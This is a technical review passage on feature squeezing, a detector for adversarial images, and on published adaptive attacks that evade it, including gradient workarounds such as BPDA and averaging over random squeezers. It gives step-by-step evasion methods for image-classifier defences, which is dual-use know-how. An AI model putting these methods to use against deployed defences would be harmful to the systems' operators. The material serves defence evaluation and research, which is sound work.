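FGSM and BIM are among the oldest and least computationally demanding attacks in the test, and Xu and colleagues were surprised that they evaded the detector most often on colour images. The published CIFAR-10 rates correspond to about 10 detections out of 48 for FGSM and 22 out of 40 for BIM. With so few examples, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 12% to 34% for FGSM and 40% to 69% for BIM. Both upper limits are still far below the detection rates for the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

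Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than the newer attacks, while their squeezers work best on small changes. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, the BIM examples had an average L2 distortion of 0.368 and a largest pixel change of 0.008. The L-infinity Carlini-Wagner examples were higher on both measures (at least 0.446 and 0.012), and the detector caught at least 98% of them.

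The choice of target may also affect detection. On both colour collections, the three untargeted attacks had the lowest detection rates. In every pair of targeted attacks whose rates differed, the detector caught more of the examples aimed at the least likely class. An untargeted attack can produce whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often one that resembles the correct class. The network may still make that mistake after squeezing, while a targeted attack towards an unlikely class may depend on finer detail that squeezing destroys. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the low rates for later research.

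The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were Carlini-Wagner attacks, with an average detection rate of 99%. The average for the three untargeted attacks was 51%. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. FGSM took about 0.02 seconds to compute each attempt. It fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 85% of the images, and the detector missed 79% of those successes, so about two thirds of all FGSM attempts would have got through.

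In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued more generally against judging defences by such averages. DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues built to compare attacks and defences, averaged results across attacks and even across different distortion norms. Carlini argued that a security test should report the most effective attack against each defence, because no attacker picks a method at random.

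He also found that DEEPSEC's versions of standard attacks were too weak. Its FGSM fooled an MNIST network 30.4% of the time at a strength of 0.3, while Carlini's version fooled the same network 66% of the time. DEEPSEC also built its attacks on undefended networks and replayed them against defended ones, so its scores mostly measure how well attacks transfer from one network to another. They are poor evidence for or against any defence it covers.

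### False alarms and the comparison with MagNet

If the CIFAR-10 detector received 10,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, the measured rates imply that it would flag about 85 of the adversarial images and 488 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only about one in seven flagged images would be adversarial. If all 100 adversarial images came from FGSM, the detector would catch 21 of them, and about one in 24 flagged images would be adversarial.

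A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Xu and colleagues used one to match the false positive rates of MagNet, Meng and Chen's autoencoder detector, which were 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. At those rates, feature squeezing caught 78.75% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, compared with MagNet's 95.61%, and 61.88% on CIFAR-10, compared with MagNet's 50.46%.

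With the stricter CIFAR-10 setting, the detector would catch about 62 of the 100 attacks in the same 10,000 images and raise about 127 false alarms. About one alarm in three would be real, but 38 attacks would go undetected instead of 15.

### Later tests by other researchers

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, compared eight detectors against attacks not designed to evade them. They trained their own classifiers and added two datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet). For feature squeezing, they used the original squeezers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the false positive rate at about 5% throughout. The table gives average detection rates for attackers with full access to the classifier and for black-box attackers, who can only submit images and read the outputs.

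| Images | Full access | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 47.9% |
| SVHN | 35.1% | 75.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.6% | 27.8% |

The MNIST result holds up well, but the CIFAR-10 rate is 43.9%, about half the original 84.53%. One likely reason is that every attack in this comparison was untargeted, and the original test averaged only 51% on its three untargeted attacks. Many of the attacks also made larger changes, and the detection rate fell close to zero for the strongest BIM and PGD examples on all three colour collections.

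The detector also missed many examples that alter an image very little, catching 39% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10 and 56% of L-infinity Carlini-Wagner examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack without requiring a confidence margin, so it could stop as soon as the label changed, as DeepFool does. A high detection threshold can let these barely successful examples pass even when squeezing restores the correct label.

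The black-box results also varied with the kind of change the attack made. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 84% of examples from HopSkipJump, which searches for small changes near the boundary between classes. It caught only 18% from the Square attack, which adds coloured squares, and 22% from an attack that rotates and shifts the whole image. Smoothing has little effect on the inside of a solid square, and it doesn't undo a rotation.

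Examples made on a substitute network were sometimes easier to catch. With an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the detector flagged 9% of the BIM examples made directly on the CIFAR-10 classifier but 54% of those transferred from a similar network. An alteration fitted to one network probably affects another less strongly, so squeezing disrupts it more easily. Across all the attacks, though, the detector flagged an average of 44.5% of transferred examples, almost the same as for direct ones.

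The 2026 tests in *Provable Adversarial Detection* used the median-only version of feature squeezing, with its 20% false positive setting, as a baseline for a new detector that rounds pixel values to prime numbers. Leaving out the other squeezers probably costs little on CIFAR-10, given how little they added in the original test. The higher false positive rate should make attacks easier to catch. These are its CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network:

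| Attack | Detection rate | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| AutoAttack (a set of four attacks) | 86.5% | 82.7% |
| PGD | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| Patch (a conspicuous printed square) | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| FGSM | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Universal perturbation (one pattern for all images) | 28.5% | 53.7% |
| Rotation by 8 degrees | 26.6% | 52.7% |
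| Gaussian blur | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Five random pixels | 24.0% | 51.4% |
| Noise added to the image's frequencies | 21.1% | 50.0% |

The accuracy column counts both flagged adversarial images and accepted legitimate ones, so the score for guessing depends on the mix of images in the test. Between the universal perturbation and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detection rate rises by 64.7 points and accuracy by about half that, which happens only if half the images are adversarial. Guessing would therefore score 50%, and the detector must have flagged about 21% of the legitimate images. It flagged the frequency-noise images at the same rate, so it could not tell them apart from legitimate ones. It did only slightly better on blur, rotation and random pixels.

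Those last four changes aren't fitted to the network the way a Carlini-Wagner alteration is, so they contain no delicate pattern for the median filter to break. A blurred image, for example, is already smooth, so filtering it again changes little. Detection can also depend heavily on an attack's strength. The detector caught 98% of the Square attack's examples here, where no pixel changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale, but only 18% in the 2021 comparison, where the limit was at least 32.

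Detection rates at different thresholds are hard to compare directly. AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The original CIFAR-10 detector had an AUC of 0.957 across all the attacks it was tested on. In the 2026 tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.87 against the Square attack, 0.69 against PGD and 0.52 against patches.

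Feature squeezing did little better than guessing against three attacks from 2023 and 2024, with AUCs of 0.56 for AdvAD, 0.59 for PGN and 0.53 for BSR. Results were similar for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches (0.55 to 0.61), and on ImageNet (0.55 to 0.66). PGN searches for alterations that keep working when the image changes slightly, which would also help them keep working after squeezing. Feature squeezing was still the fastest of the seven detectors tested, at 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 for MagNet and more than 100 for each of the others.

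## The 2017 attack designed against feature squeezing

Two months after Xu and colleagues first posted their feature squeezing paper, Warren He and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had an attack that beat the method. They adapted the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack to each squeezer in turn and then to the joint detector. For every image they attacked, they found an adversarial example that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. They presented the work at a USENIX security workshop in August 2017, in a paper that also describes attacks on two other combinations of defences.

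The attack targeted the April 2017 version of the detector, which used only rounding and median smoothing and also compared the model's predictions on the two squeezed copies with each other.

### The setup and the loss

The attacker in these tests knows the network's design and weights, the squeezers, and the rule that combines them. Warren He and colleagues used the same network designs as Xu and colleagues. They drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and attacked the rest. Their attacks on feature squeezing were untargeted.

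The loss has the same form as in the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack:

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

F(x′) is the vector of logits for the altered image, and y is the correct label. J is a penalty that stays high while y has the top logit. An optimiser repeatedly makes a small change to x′ in the direction the gradient gives.

Without squeezing, this attack needed an average L2 distortion of 1.38 on MNIST and 0.214 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over all the pixel values in an image, that is a change of about 0.05 per value on MNIST and about 0.004 on CIFAR-10, or one step on the 0–255 scale.

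### Getting past the rounding

Rounding breaks this procedure because the optimiser uses the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the loss. At 1 bit, pixel values of 0.38 and 0.381 both round to 0, so the classifier receives the same input and the gradient is zero. The rounded value changes only when the pixel crosses 0.5, where it jumps and so has no gradient either. J therefore gives the optimiser no direction for any pixel. Only the distortion term has a usable gradient, and following it leads back to the original image.

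He and colleagues solved this with two versions of the classifier. One leaves out the rounding and has ordinary gradients, so the optimiser can work on it. The other includes the rounding, and the attacker uses it only to test the results:

1. Start from the original image plus a small random alteration.
2. Take one optimisation step against the classifier without rounding.
3. Round a copy of the new image and classify the copy. If the label is wrong, save the unrounded image as a candidate.
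4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the optimiser finishes.
5. Start again from other random alterations, and keep the candidate with the lowest L2 distortion.

This procedure does not steer the image towards surviving the rounding. In the June preprint of the paper, He and colleagues wrote that they relied on "the optimizer stumbling across" images that survived it, and that success was not guaranteed in general. The random restarts give the optimiser more chances to find one.

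It worked on nearly every image. These are the MNIST results:

| Bits per pixel | Success rate | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no reduction) | 100% | 1.38 |
| 7 | 100% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 100% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.44 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.86 |

Rounding to 3 bits or more made no real difference. The averages at 6 and 7 bits are slightly below the average without rounding, so gaps of about 0.05 probably come from randomness in the search.

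Rounding to 1 bit did make the attack harder, nearly tripling the distortion. To change what the classifier receives, the attacker has to push a pixel across 0.5, which means changing a pure black or white pixel by at least half the full range. An alteration with an L2 size of 1.38 can do that to at most 7 such pixels, and one with a size of 3.86 to at most 59, out of 784 in the image. Grey pixels along the edges of a stroke need a smaller change.

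On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues tested 3-bit rounding, which Xu and colleagues had recommended as a good balance between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 0.945, compared with 0.214 for the undefended classifier. The larger distortion, if spread evenly over an image, would still change each color value by only about four steps on the 0–255 scale. He and colleagues called the distortions small on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That description is debatable for MNIST, and Xu and colleagues later disputed it.

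The preprint also describes a second method, Gumbel-Softmax reparameterisation, which does pass gradients through the rounding. It gives each pixel a set of probabilities over the allowed shades, draws an image from those probabilities, and uses the gradients to adjust the probabilities. This method also succeeded on every image, but with higher distortion, about 7.5 for 1-bit MNIST and 2.32 for 3-bit CIFAR-10. Every image it produces is already rounded. Rounding an unaltered CIFAR-10 image to 3 bits moves it an average distance of 2.27 from the original, so the rounding accounts for nearly all of the 2.32.

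Submitting already rounded images could still help an attacker evade the detector, although He and colleagues did not test this. Rounding to 1 bit leaves a pure black-and-white digit unchanged, so the classifier gives the same prediction before and after, and that squeezer's L1 score is 0. The attacker would then only have to get past the median filter.

### Getting past the median filter

The median filter needs no such workaround because its output is always a copy of one of the pixel values in the window. A slight change to that pixel changes the output by the same amount, while slight changes to the other pixels have no effect. The gradient is therefore 1 for that pixel and 0 for the rest, and the optimiser can use it.

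TensorFlow, the software library that He and colleagues used, had no median filter, so they wrote one. They placed it in front of the classifier, treated the two as a single model, and ran the ordinary attack on that. It fooled the smoothed classifier on every image:

| Images | Median window | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 2 by 2 | 1.57 |
| MNIST | 3 by 3 | 1.29 |
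| MNIST | 5 by 5 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 by 2 | 0.205 |

Smoothing modestly increased the distortion the attacker needed with the 2 by 2 window on MNIST, but not in any other case. The 5 by 5 window reduced the distortion needed by more than half, probably because heavy smoothing removes so much of a digit's strokes that the network is already close to misclassifying it.

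In the static tests, 2 by 2 smoothing had looked like the best single squeezer for CIFAR-10, but the attacks that produced those examples had not accounted for smoothing. When the filter was included in the model under attack, the optimiser found alterations that still worked after smoothing and were no larger than before.

### Getting past the joint detector

To beat the whole detector, an adversarial example has to get a wrong label from the classifier and also keep the three predictions close together. He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier side by side, one on the image as received and one on the smoothed image, and gave the optimiser gradients from both in equal measure. They describe this in words. Written out, with m for the median filter, it comes to roughly:

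‖x′ − x‖² + c · [J(F(x′), y) + J(F(m(x′)), y)]

The attack leaves the rounded copy out of the loss because it supplies no gradient, and uses it only when testing candidates. The attacker computes the L1 score from all three predictions and saves an image only if the classifier mislabels it and the score is below 0.3076. The April preprint used that threshold for 1-bit rounding alone, and it is slightly stricter than the preprint's threshold for the two squeezers together.

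This loss doesn't include the L1 score, but two predictions that are both confident in the same wrong class will have a low score anyway. The attack fails if the model confidently puts the two copies in different wrong classes, say a 3 for the original and an 8 for the smoothed image, because the score is then close to 2 and the attacker has to discard the image. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as including an extra penalty for the L1 distance, and the slides from He and colleagues' workshop talk also list a low L1 distance among the aims of the loss. This penalty would help the optimiser avoid such mismatches. The success rates have the same meaning under either description, because every saved example had to pass the complete detector.

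| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | 1-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median | 3-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median |
| Success rate against the joint detector | 100% | 100% |
| Average L2 distortion, no defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Average L2 distortion, median alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Average L2 distortion, rounding alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Average L2 distortion, joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |
| Average L1 score of the adversarial examples | 0.209 | 0.168 |

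On MNIST, beating the joint detector took 23% more distortion than beating rounding alone. When Xu and colleagues later ran the code, the attack took roughly 20 seconds per MNIST image, about 60 times as long as the standard L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, but still a short wait for an attacker with a particular image in mind.

The CIFAR-10 attack examples had an average L1 score of 0.168, while the unaltered images averaged 0.225, so by this measure the attacks looked less suspicious on average than the unaltered images. The comparison is a little unfair because the attacker discarded every example that scored above 0.3076, while the average for unaltered images includes a few very high scores. When Xu and colleagues later tested 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, they had to set the threshold at 1.78 to keep false alarms to 5%. If about 5% of the unaltered images here scored that high, they alone would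 add nearly 0.09 to the average, and a typical unaltered image might well score below 0.168.

The attack is still convincing on CIFAR-10, because a threshold of 0.3076 is so strict there that the detector would reject far too many legitimate images. On MNIST, the threshold was much looser than it needed to be. Xu and colleagues later used 0.0029, far below the 0.209 that these examples averaged, and pointed this out in their reply.

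### Why the joint attack needed less distortion on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, defeating the whole detector took less distortion (0.601) than defeating rounding alone (0.945), although rounding is part of the detector. An image passes the detector only if the classifier makes nearly the same prediction before and after rounding. If the classifier is confidently wrong about the unrounded image, it must also be wrong about the rounded copy, so the image defeats rounding alone too. A good attack on rounding alone should therefore have found an image at least as close to the original. This suggests that the attack on rounding was poorly optimised and that 0.945 overstates the distortion needed to defeat rounding.

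The argument doesn't hold for images on which the classifier is uncertain, because rounding can then restore the correct label while the L1 score stays low. The gap between two class probabilities can't change by more than the L1 score, so this can happen only if the wrong class leads the correct one by less than 0.3076. Such an image gets past the detector, but it would have failed against a defense that used rounding alone.

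He and colleagues pointed to this kind of gap in their talk, noting that the attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest component completely. This could matter quite a lot here, because an attack that minimises distortion tends to end up near the boundary between two classes, where one class's lead over the other is small. Counting how many of the joint attack's images keep a wrong label after rounding would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't give that number.

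Poor optimisation is probably still a large part of the explanation. The rounding attack optimised against a classifier with no squeezing, which it could fool with an average distortion of 0.214. Rounding a CIFAR-10 image to 3 bits changes it by about ten times that much, so an alteration just big enough to fool the classifier without rounding survives rounding mostly by luck. The joint attack also used gradients from the smoothed copy, which favour alterations that withstand some loss of detail and may therefore help with rounding too.

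The results for rounding alone also look uneven. The sample images that He and colleagues show have distortions from 0.02 to 0.95, but the overall average is 0.945, so some of the other images must have needed much more distortion. One would expect such variation from a search that depends on luck.

The 0.945 distortion and the others in the table are best treated as upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. The CIFAR-10 figures therefore can't show whether adding the median filter to rounding made the defence harder to beat.

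### Backward pass differentiable approximation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a more direct way to attack through rounding, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, from the image to the prediction and the loss, and a backward pass, from the loss to the pixels. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, including the rounding, but in the backward pass it replaces the rounding with a similar function that has a usable gradient.

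For rounding, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. Take a pixel with a value of 0.475 and a 3-bit squeezer, whose shades are the multiples of 1/7:

1. Round the image. The pixel becomes 3/7, or about 0.43.
2. Run the classifier on the rounded image and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards to get the gradient for each rounded pixel. Suppose it shows that a brighter pixel would help the attack.
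4. Apply this gradient to the unrounded pixel, as if the rounding had not happened. With a step size of 0.01, the pixel moves to 0.485.
5. If the altered image is now outside the distortion limit, move it back to the limit. Then start again from step 1.

After the second round the pixel is at 0.495 and still rounds to 3/7, so the value the classifier receives for it has not changed. After the third round it is at 0.505 and rounds to 4/7, about 0.57. The attacker has moved the pixel by 0.03, and rounding has turned that into a change of 0.14. Many single steps have no effect on the prediction, but they add up in the unrounded image until a pixel crosses a rounding boundary. This is one reason BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

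With f for the classifier and g for the rounding, the approximation is:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The 2017 attack instead dropped the rounding from both passes, so it computed the classifier's gradients on an unrounded image. When Athalye and colleagues replaced a component in both passes on two other defences, the attack didn't work at all on one and was many times less effective than BPDA on the other. Neither defence was plain rounding, but these results are another reason to suspect that a better attack would have needed less than 0.945.

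Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA on a set of input transformations by Guo and colleagues, which included bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. The strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. Athalye's team picked 1,000 random photographs and a random target class for each. They used BPDA with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and averaged the gradients over several random draws for randomized transformations. Against the strongest defence, the attack produced the chosen wrong class every time, reducing accuracy to 0%, within the smallest distortion limit that Guo and colleagues had considered.

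Those defences classify the transformed image without comparing it with the original, so the test did not cover a detector like feature squeezing. But with BPDA, an attacker could add a third term to the loss for the rounded copy and get a gradient from every branch of the detector, which the joint attack lacked. Non-local means should be no harder to include, because the attacker only has to run the filter forwards, and its output stays close to its input at the detector's mild settings.

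### Later evidence on attacking through rounding

BPDA soon became a standard tool. The software library described in *advertorch v0.1* (2019) lets a user apply the identity version to any preprocessing step in one line of code. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still uses BPDA, with up to 200 steps, to test a new method for cleaning adversarial images.

However, BPDA depends on the replacement being a good match. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list it as ineffective against defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that partly rebuilds the image. The identity function approximates that process poorly. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that approximate gradients can make this kind of defence look stronger than it is, and computes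 exact gradients instead. The problem is smaller for feature squeezing because rounding and light smoothing change an image much less.

BPDA can hide a weakness if the defence already has useful gradients. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found this in SABRE, a defence that filters images before classifying them. Its developers had tested it with an unnecessary BPDA step, which replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. When Carlini removed that step, accuracy under attack on MNIST fell below 5%, and to 0% with more attack iterations.

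The developers then released new versions of the code, two of which added rounding. One rounded CIFAR-10 images to 3 bits. This made the gradients exactly zero, and the defence appeared to classify 90% of attacked images correctly. Carlini switched the rounding off while making the adversarial examples, switched it back on to test them, and reduced the accuracy to 0%. This is essentially the 2017 method, and it worked here without BPDA.

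One-bit rounding on MNIST was harder to attack. Another version of SABRE turned every pixel black or white, and Carlini's attack, this time with BPDA, succeeded on only 21% of images. When he changed the rounding to eleven shades, the attack succeeded on all of them. Better gradients can't help much with black-and-white rounding if the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, the usual MNIST limit, because rounding then restores every pixel that was pure black or white. The 2017 attack had no limit on how much it could change each pixel.

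## The authors' reply: a tighter threshold, a distortion limit and random squeezing

Xu and colleagues answered the 2017 attack in the NDSS version of their paper, posted in December 2017. They ran the attack against their final MNIST detector, using code that He and colleagues had shared. They replied that the attack fails far more often against a tighter threshold, that its successful images are too distorted to count, and that a defender can make the squeezers random. All their experiments on these points used MNIST. A 2019 attack on colour images stayed within a fixed distortion limit and still got past the detector for nearly every image.

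### A tighter threshold

The rerun started from the same 100 digits as the static tests and kept the attack's original settings, except that an adversarial image now had to score below 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The untargeted attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. Xu and colleagues also tried two targeted versions, which succeeded on 44% of the images when the target was the next class and 24% when it was the least likely class.

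They attributed the drop to the lower threshold and to their MNIST network, which differed from the one in the original attack. The detector also no longer compared the two squeezed copies with each other. Because these all changed at once, the results don't show how much of the drop came from the threshold. The threshold must have mattered, though, because a confident wrong prediction now has to stay almost the same after squeezing to avoid detection, and the attack has no gradient from the rounded copy to help with that.

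The 68% is still a poor measure of the detector's strength. With no limit on distortion, an attacker could replace the whole image with a clean picture of another digit, and the detector would accept about 96% of such pictures. A good attack without a limit should therefore succeed nearly every time. Athalye and colleagues, in their work on obfuscated gradients, treat a lower rate as a sign that the attack is optimising badly. Xu and colleagues also thought that success rates without a limit were weak evidence about robustness, but they presented this as a criticism of the attack.

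The successful untargeted examples had an average L2 distortion of 2.80, compared with 4.76 in the original attack on the looser detector. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and the lower average excludes the 32 images on which the attack failed, which were probably the hardest. But they provide no evidence that beating the tighter threshold takes unusually large changes to the images on which the attack works.

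Xu and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no TensorFlow version of the non-local means filter. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes a competing detector, also points out that their tests against attackers who knew of the defence covered only MNIST. This is a serious gap, because the thresholds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are much looser than on MNIST. He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples had an average score of only 0.168. Those examples were tested against a different pair of squeezers, without non-local means, so the final detector might catch some of them, but not because of a tighter threshold.

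### A limit on the distortion

Xu and colleagues' more basic objection was that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. In its successful examples, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 for the untargeted attack and almost 0.9 for the targeted ones, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. Both groups judged the distortions from sample images, but He and colleagues had called them very small, while Xu and colleagues considered many of the images unrecognisable or obviously suspicious.

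Xu and colleagues then clipped the changes so that no pixel's value differed from the original by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.3, which is common in MNIST research, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for both targeted attacks.

Clipping a finished example is a much weaker attack than searching within the limit from the start. Suppose an attacker has to raise a weighted sum by 16.4 to change the label. Two pixels have a weight of 4, and fifty have a weight of 1. The smallest L2 change that works moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, by 0.8 for the two heavy pixels and 0.2 for the rest:

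2 × 4 × 0.8 + 50 × 1 × 0.2 = 16.4

Clipping this at 0.3 reduces the changes to the two heavy pixels and leaves the others at 0.2, so the sum rises by only 12.4 and the attack fails. An attack that works within the limit would also change the fifty light pixels by 0.3, which would raise the sum by 17.4, enough to succeed.

Rounding makes clipping even more damaging. If the attack turns a black pixel into a light grey of 0.8, the pixel becomes white in the rounded copy. Clipping lowers the pixel to 0.3, which rounds back to black. The rounded copy then looks almost like the original digit, so the classifier labels it correctly again and the detector measures a large disagreement.

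The limit is also stricter than the one in the paper's static tests. Xu and colleagues counted the L0 Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST as successful attacks, although a limit of 0.3 would have ruled them out.

Even so, a limit of 0.3 favours the defender on MNIST. Rounding undoes changes that small to nearly black or nearly white pixels, so the attacker can change the rounded copy only through the grey pixels, which are mostly at the edges of strokes. The attacker can't ignore the rounded copy, because an image passes the 0.0029 threshold only if the classifier also gets that copy wrong or comes very close to a tie.

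A proper search within the limit would probably do better than 1%. In the static tests, FGSM at a strength of 0.3 left about 7% of the test digits misclassified even after 1-bit rounding, though it takes a single step and ignores the squeezer. Those images would still have to pass the comparison, so 7% is not an estimate of how many would get through. No published attack appears to optimise against the MNIST detector within the 0.3 limit, so the detector's strength there is unknown. Sharma and Chen (2018) found in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that an iterative attack that ignored the detector needed a limit of about 0.9 to get every image through.

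### An attack within a limit on colour images

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, ran the missing kind of attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as a baseline for their own detector. They used 1,000 images from each collection and all three types of squeezer, including non-local means. With g for the classifier, sⱼ for the squeezers and t for the target class, the PGD version of their attack minimises:

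cross-entropy(g(x′), t) + Σⱼ ‖g(x′) − g(sⱼ(x′))‖₁

The first term is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. The second adds up the L1 scores from the three squeezers, and lowering this sum also lowers the maximum that the detector uses. Yu and colleagues used BPDA for rounding and non-local means, so their attack, unlike the 2017 one, had a gradient from every copy of the image. They kept every pixel within 0.1 of its original value during the search.

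They also tested a version that replaced the first term with the Carlini-Wagner loss. These are the shares of adversarial examples that feature squeezing flagged:

| Images | Loss | At 20% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 9.6% | 2.1% |

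The detector flagged legitimate images more often than adversarial ones in every row. With the original 5% setting, it would have caught even fewer attacks.

A change of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it often distorts the image noticeably. This large limit explains part of the ImageNet result. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught only 2% of Carlini-Wagner examples made with the same limit but without taking the detector into account. It caught 67% of PGD examples made that way, so evading it with PGD depended on designing the attack around the detector. Yu and colleagues report no attack designed around feature squeezing at the smaller limit of 0.03. Their results show that the detector can be evaded on colour images at a limit of 0.1, but not whether it can be evaded with changes that nobody would notice.

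### Random cutoffs

Xu and colleagues also proposed choosing part of the squeezing operation at random for each input, because an attacker has to know the exact operation to search for an image that survives it. They suggested randomly moving the cutoff for 1-bit rounding, perhaps separately for each pixel, or smoothing over randomly chosen regions instead of a fixed 2 by 2 window.

The authors tested a random cutoff drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, which puts about 95% of cutoffs between 0.375 and 0.625. This weakens attacks that move pixels only just past 0.5. A pixel at 0.51 always turns white with the fixed cutoff, but only about 56% of the time with a random one. A pixel at 0.60 turns white about 95% of the time with a random cutoff.

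An attacker who expects random cutoffs can prepare for them. Xu and colleagues simulated this by attacking three cutoffs together, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives success rates with no limit on distortion, averaged over ten runs for the random detector:

| Detector | Cutoffs in the attack | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 0.5 | 68% | 44% | 24% |
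| Random cutoff | 0.5 | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Adapting the attack to the randomness restored much of its lost success. For the least likely class, its success rate was 4.5 points higher than the 24% against the fixed detector. With 100 images, that difference may be chance. But a random cutoff shouldn't make the detector easier to beat, so the result is another hint that the original attack searched poorly.

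Along with this improvement, the average L2 distortion of the successful examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for the untargeted attack, from 4.14 to 5.48 for the next class and from 4.67 to 5.76 for the least likely class. Xu and colleagues again described many of the images as unrecognisable. They did not report how often the random detector flags legitimate digits, so it's unclear whether the threshold of 0.0029 would still keep false alarms near 5%.

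### Averaging over the random choices

A more thorough way to attack a random defence already existed when Xu and colleagues replied. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for an image that works on average over all the random choices. The attacker needs to know only how the defender makes those choices, not which one the defender will make for a particular image.

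The average loss over every possible choice is usually too expensive to compute, so the attacker estimates its gradient from a few samples at each step. With t₁ to tₘ for m random versions of the transformation, f for the classifier and J for the loss:

average gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(f(tᵢ(x′)))

Against the random cutoff, one step of the attack would go as follows:

1. Draw several cutoffs from the defender's distribution, such as 0.43, 0.49 and 0.58.
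2. Round the current image with each cutoff and run the classifier on every result. A pixel at 0.51 turns white with the first two cutoffs and black with the third.
3. Compute a gradient for each version, using BPDA to get through the rounding.
4. Average the gradients, move the image a small step, and draw new cutoffs.

Over many steps, this favours pixel values that stay on the right side of nearly every cutoff. Xu and colleagues' three-cutoff attack was a crude version of this. It used the same three cutoffs throughout and did not compute a gradient through the rounding.

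Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues designed the method for physical objects, which a camera sees from different angles and in different light. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and a classifier assigned the altered images to the chosen wrong class under an average of 96.4% of random rotations, shifts, rescalings and changes in brightness and noise. They also 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration, which fits the higher distortions in the three-cutoff attack.

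Yu and colleagues provide a closer test of random squeezing in a detector. One part of their detector adds random noise to an image and measures the L1 distance between the predictions before and after, so the noise acts as a kind of random squeezer. This part easily detected attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When the attack averaged over noise samples and used its most effective settings, this part on its own caught 6.6% of PGD examples on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate, which made the random noise about as easy to evade as a fixed squeezer.

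Many random defences can be broken without averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, retested five defences that earlier researchers had broken with expectation over transformation. They used only one random draw per step, and in most cases more steps or a smaller step size. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Each step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps already does much of the averaging. Sampling several draws per step helped only when the randomness was strong. Against heavy random noise, it raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.3% for the same number of gradient computations.

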